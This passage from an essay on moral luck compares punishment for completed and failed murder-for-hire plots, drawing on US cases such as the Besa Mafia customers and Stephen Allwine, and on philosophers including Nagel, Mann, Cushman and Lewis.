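The American statute that covers such people, section 1958 of the federal criminal code (in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), makes it a crime to travel between states, or use the mail or another means of interstate commerce, with the intent that someone commit a murder for payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Murder-for-Hire*, an archived manual for prosecutors, explains that Congress meant the statute to cover both the killer and the customer, and that one interstate telephone call is enough. The offence is complete once the person has made the call with that intention, even if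 the killer does not exist, so the statute does not require an attempt in the usual sense.

Kristy Felkins, of Fallon, Nevada, was one of the customers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman* (2023) states that she paid Besa Mafia about $5,000 to have her ex-husband murdered and corresponded regularly with its administrator from February to May 2016. She never got her money back. A judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

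Jessica Sledge of Mississippi, whose case did not involve Besa Mafia, paid $10,000 in 2021 to an FBI agent posing as a hitman. CoinGeek's *Woman behind BTC murder for hire plot faces 10 years in prison* reports that she received ten years, the most the statute allows for a single offence if nobody is hurt. Her intended victim was as safe as Felkins's, because an undercover agent is as unlikely as a swindler to carry out the killing.

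Stephen Allwine's case ended in the death of his wife, Amy. In February 2016, someone using the name "dogdayGod" wrote to Besa Mafia to have her killed, according to the Minnesota court opinion published by Justia (2023). Prosecutors said that this was Allwine. The Star Tribune's *Stephen Allwine found guilty of killing his wife, staging death as suicide* reports that prosecutors told the jury he was having affairs, his church discouraged divorce, and the site had cheated him of thousands of dollars. In May a hacker published the site's customer records, which the FBI studied closely, according to VICE's *A Fake Dark Web Hitman Site is Linked to a Real Murder*.

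Amy Allwine died at home that November of a gunshot wound to the head. Her husband called the emergency services to report a suicide. Detectives noticed that the gun lay on her left side, although she was right-handed, and that somebody had moved the body and tried to clean up. In January 2018 a jury convicted her husband of premeditated murder. He received life without parole, according to CBS News' *Stephen Allwine Sentenced To Life In Prison For Murdering Wife*. He told the court that he had not hurt her, according to the Star Tribune's *Stephen Allwine, speaking for the first time*. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected a further appeal in 2023.

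If the jury was right, Allwine first tried to have his wife killed at a distance and, when that failed, shot her himself. This is the danger the Code's drafters had in mind when they told judges to look at the person as well as the method. It also suggests that some people who choose a remote method could bring themselves to use a direct one. But this is only one case, and it attracted attention because of how it ended, so we cannot tell from it how many of the other customers would have done the same.

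Federal prosecutions continue, but they are few. TRAC's court statistics page, *Use of interstate commerce facilities in the commission of murder-for-hire*, counts 27 convictions under section 1958 in fiscal year 2026, from October 2025 up to May. Most murder-for-hire plots need no website. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Palestinian Immigrant Sentenced to 35 years in Murder for Hire Scheme* (2026) describes a man convicted in January 2026 over two plots against people he regarded as enemies. FOX 29's *North Carolina man gets over 15 years for Philadelphia murder-for-hire plot* (2026) describes Xin Guang Guo, who tried to hire someone to kill his former business partner and the partner's lover. He pleaded guilty to two counts and received 188 months. His sentence could exceed the ten-year limit because that limit applies to each count.

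### The price of a working wire

All these laws punish people who fail, but they punish success more.

| Law | If the victim dies | If nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| England | Murder, with a compulsory life sentence | Attempted murder, with any sentence up to life |
| Model Penal Code | Murder, a felony of the first degree | Attempted murder, a felony of the second degree |
| Section 1958 | Death, life imprisonment or a fine of up to $250,000 | Up to ten years in prison, a fine, or both |

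For most other crimes, the Code puts an attempt in the same grade as the completed offence, so attempted burglary is graded as seriously as burglary. It automatically gives attempts a lower grade only for the most serious crimes.

Mann thinks that attempted murder should be punished as severely as murder. He describes two men with rifles. Alpha takes careful aim and kills the man who was about to expose his embezzling. Gamma has the same plan and motive, but a mosquito lands on his nose as he squeezes the trigger, and he misses. Mann finds no good reason to punish Gamma less, whether punishment is meant to deter people, reform them or keep them locked up. He suggests measuring the difference in punishment by dividing a jurisdiction's average sentence for murder by its average sentence for attempted murder. If the averages are fifty years and five, the index is ten. Mann thinks the index should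 be one everywhere.

Under section 1958, the longest prison term for a murder-for-hire plot that kills someone is roughly six times the longest for one that harms nobody, if we count a life sentence as sixty years, as Mann does.

His view also applies to praise. Two people each give a banker money to pass on to charity. The banker tosses a coin, steals one donation and passes on the other. Mann thinks both donors deserve the same praise, and most of us would agree. It would be odd to hold that luck cannot reduce the credit for a good attempt but can reduce the blame for a bad one.

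### Thomas Nagel on luck

In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel argues that two of our beliefs conflict. We think people are not to blame for what they cannot control, yet we blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim happened to be wearing a bulletproof vest. The person who presses the button has no more control over whether it is connected than the gunman has over what his victim wears.

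Nagel thinks that judging people only by their choices, and ignoring the results, does not solve the problem of luck, because luck affects choices too. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Most people never find a stranger with a box at their door, and some of them would press the button if they did. If luck cannot make one person guiltier than another, Norma seems no guiltier than a neighbour who would have pressed it but never got the offer. Her character is also partly a matter of luck. Nagel fears that if we subtract everything a person did not control, there may be nobody left to blame.

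This difficulty is real, but we can count some kinds of luck without counting all of them. Norma chose to press the button. Her neighbour, however weak her character, has made no such choice, so she has done nothing to be blamed for. If two women press the buttons on identical boxes and only one box works, both have made the choice, for the same reasons and with the same beliefs. Norma's choice is a good reason to judge her differently from her neighbour, but that reason does not apply to the two women.

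### Whether people blame the lucky less

Nagel assumed that most of us blame people more when things turn out badly. Fiery Cushman tested this in *Crime and Punishment* (2008) using short stories. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her classmate is holding. Its eight versions vary whether she wants to burn the classmate's hand, whether she believes she will, and whether she does. Participants answered one of four questions, about how wrong her behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. Whether she hurt anybody mainly affected the answers about blame and punishment, the pattern that Kupfer and colleagues describe in their review.

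Cushman also asked people about a runner who tries to poison a rival by putting poppy seeds in his food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to them. In one version the rival is unharmed. In another he dies because he is allergic to hazelnuts, which the cook happened to use. Oddly, people wanted to punish the runner less when the rival died, although the runner had done the same thing in both versions. Cushman's explanation is that a death makes us look for whoever caused it, and we partly excuse the poisoner when we find that he didn't. If nobody dies, we never start this search.

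English judges avoided that mistake in *R v White* (1910). A man put cyanide in his mother's drink, and she died soon afterwards of heart failure unrelated to the poison. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder. The presser would probably be treated the same way if the box were empty but the stranger the offerer had in mind happened to die of a stroke that night.

Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery challenged Nagel's assumption more directly in *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019). They described two people who behaved in the same way, one of whom was unlucky and caused harm. When participants judged both people side by side, the great majority considered them equally blameworthy, and their behaviour equally wrong and equally permissible. Judgements about punishment depended more on the outcome than the other three did. When each participant read about only one of the two people, the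 outcome affected all four judgements. Kneer and Machery concluded that this was because people who learned that harm had occurred thought it had been more likely all along, and so thought the person more negligent.

That explanation fits carelessness better than murder, and we have stipulated that the presser was sure the stranger would die. Even so, someone who hears only about the empty box may suspect that she half knew it was a hoax, and so blame her less. A reader who compares her with the owner of a working box, knowing that both were equally sure, does not have that reason to blame her less.

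### Reasons to let results count

So the failed presser seems to deserve as much blame as the successful one, though she is to blame for fewer things. The woman with the working box has killed someone. She owes his children, if he had any, an explanation, and no apology could be adequate. The woman with the empty box may owe the stranger an apology for trying. She should be very relieved to learn that the box was empty, and it would be a bad sign if she were not. Her relief makes sense because the man is alive, but the discovery doesn't show that she is a better person than she thought.

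This difference can justify calling one woman a murderer and the other an attempted murderer, since that is what they are, without justifying different prison terms.

A more practical argument for the lighter sentence is that it gives a presser whose first box failed a reason not to ask for a second. If trying and failing carried the same penalty as killing, she would risk no extra punishment by trying again. The argument works only if she knows the law and thinks the police may catch her, and it would justify a modest reduction more easily than a large one. Mann is too quick to object that the lighter sentence has no useful purpose, although this purpose has little to do with what she deserves.

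David Lewis offers a more ingenious defence in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He imagines a state that punishes attempted murder by lottery. Someone who exposed a victim to a certain risk of death must draw lots, with the same risk of a terrible punishment. Two people who made the same attempt would both be sentenced to that risk, even if only one of them lost the draw and suffered the punishment. Lewis suggests that our own practice is a disguised lottery of this kind, in which the bullet's hitting or missing takes the place of drawing lots.

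Suppose the offerer owns a hundred boxes, twenty of them faulty, and picks one at random for each presser. Every presser exposes a stranger to an 80% risk of death and runs an 80% risk of the sentence for murder. On Lewis's account they have all received equal treatment, although eighty go to prison for life and twenty get ten years. Wholehearted attempts are more likely to succeed, so they also carry more risk for the people who make them. Lewis argues that if such a lottery is unjust, the reason cannot simply be that equally guilty people receive different punishments. He does not claim that the lottery is just.

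Many of us would still object to a judge who rolled dice in open court, and it is not obvious why we should feel better because the dice were inside a box. The argument has a further weakness when the button was never connected. If all the offerer's boxes are empty, no presser puts anyone at risk, and none has any chance of the heavier sentence. A customer of Besa Mafia was in that position. Someone who paid a real killer the same sum on the same day, with the same hopes and no better information, would have faced the possibility of life in prison. Only luck put these two customers in different lotteries.
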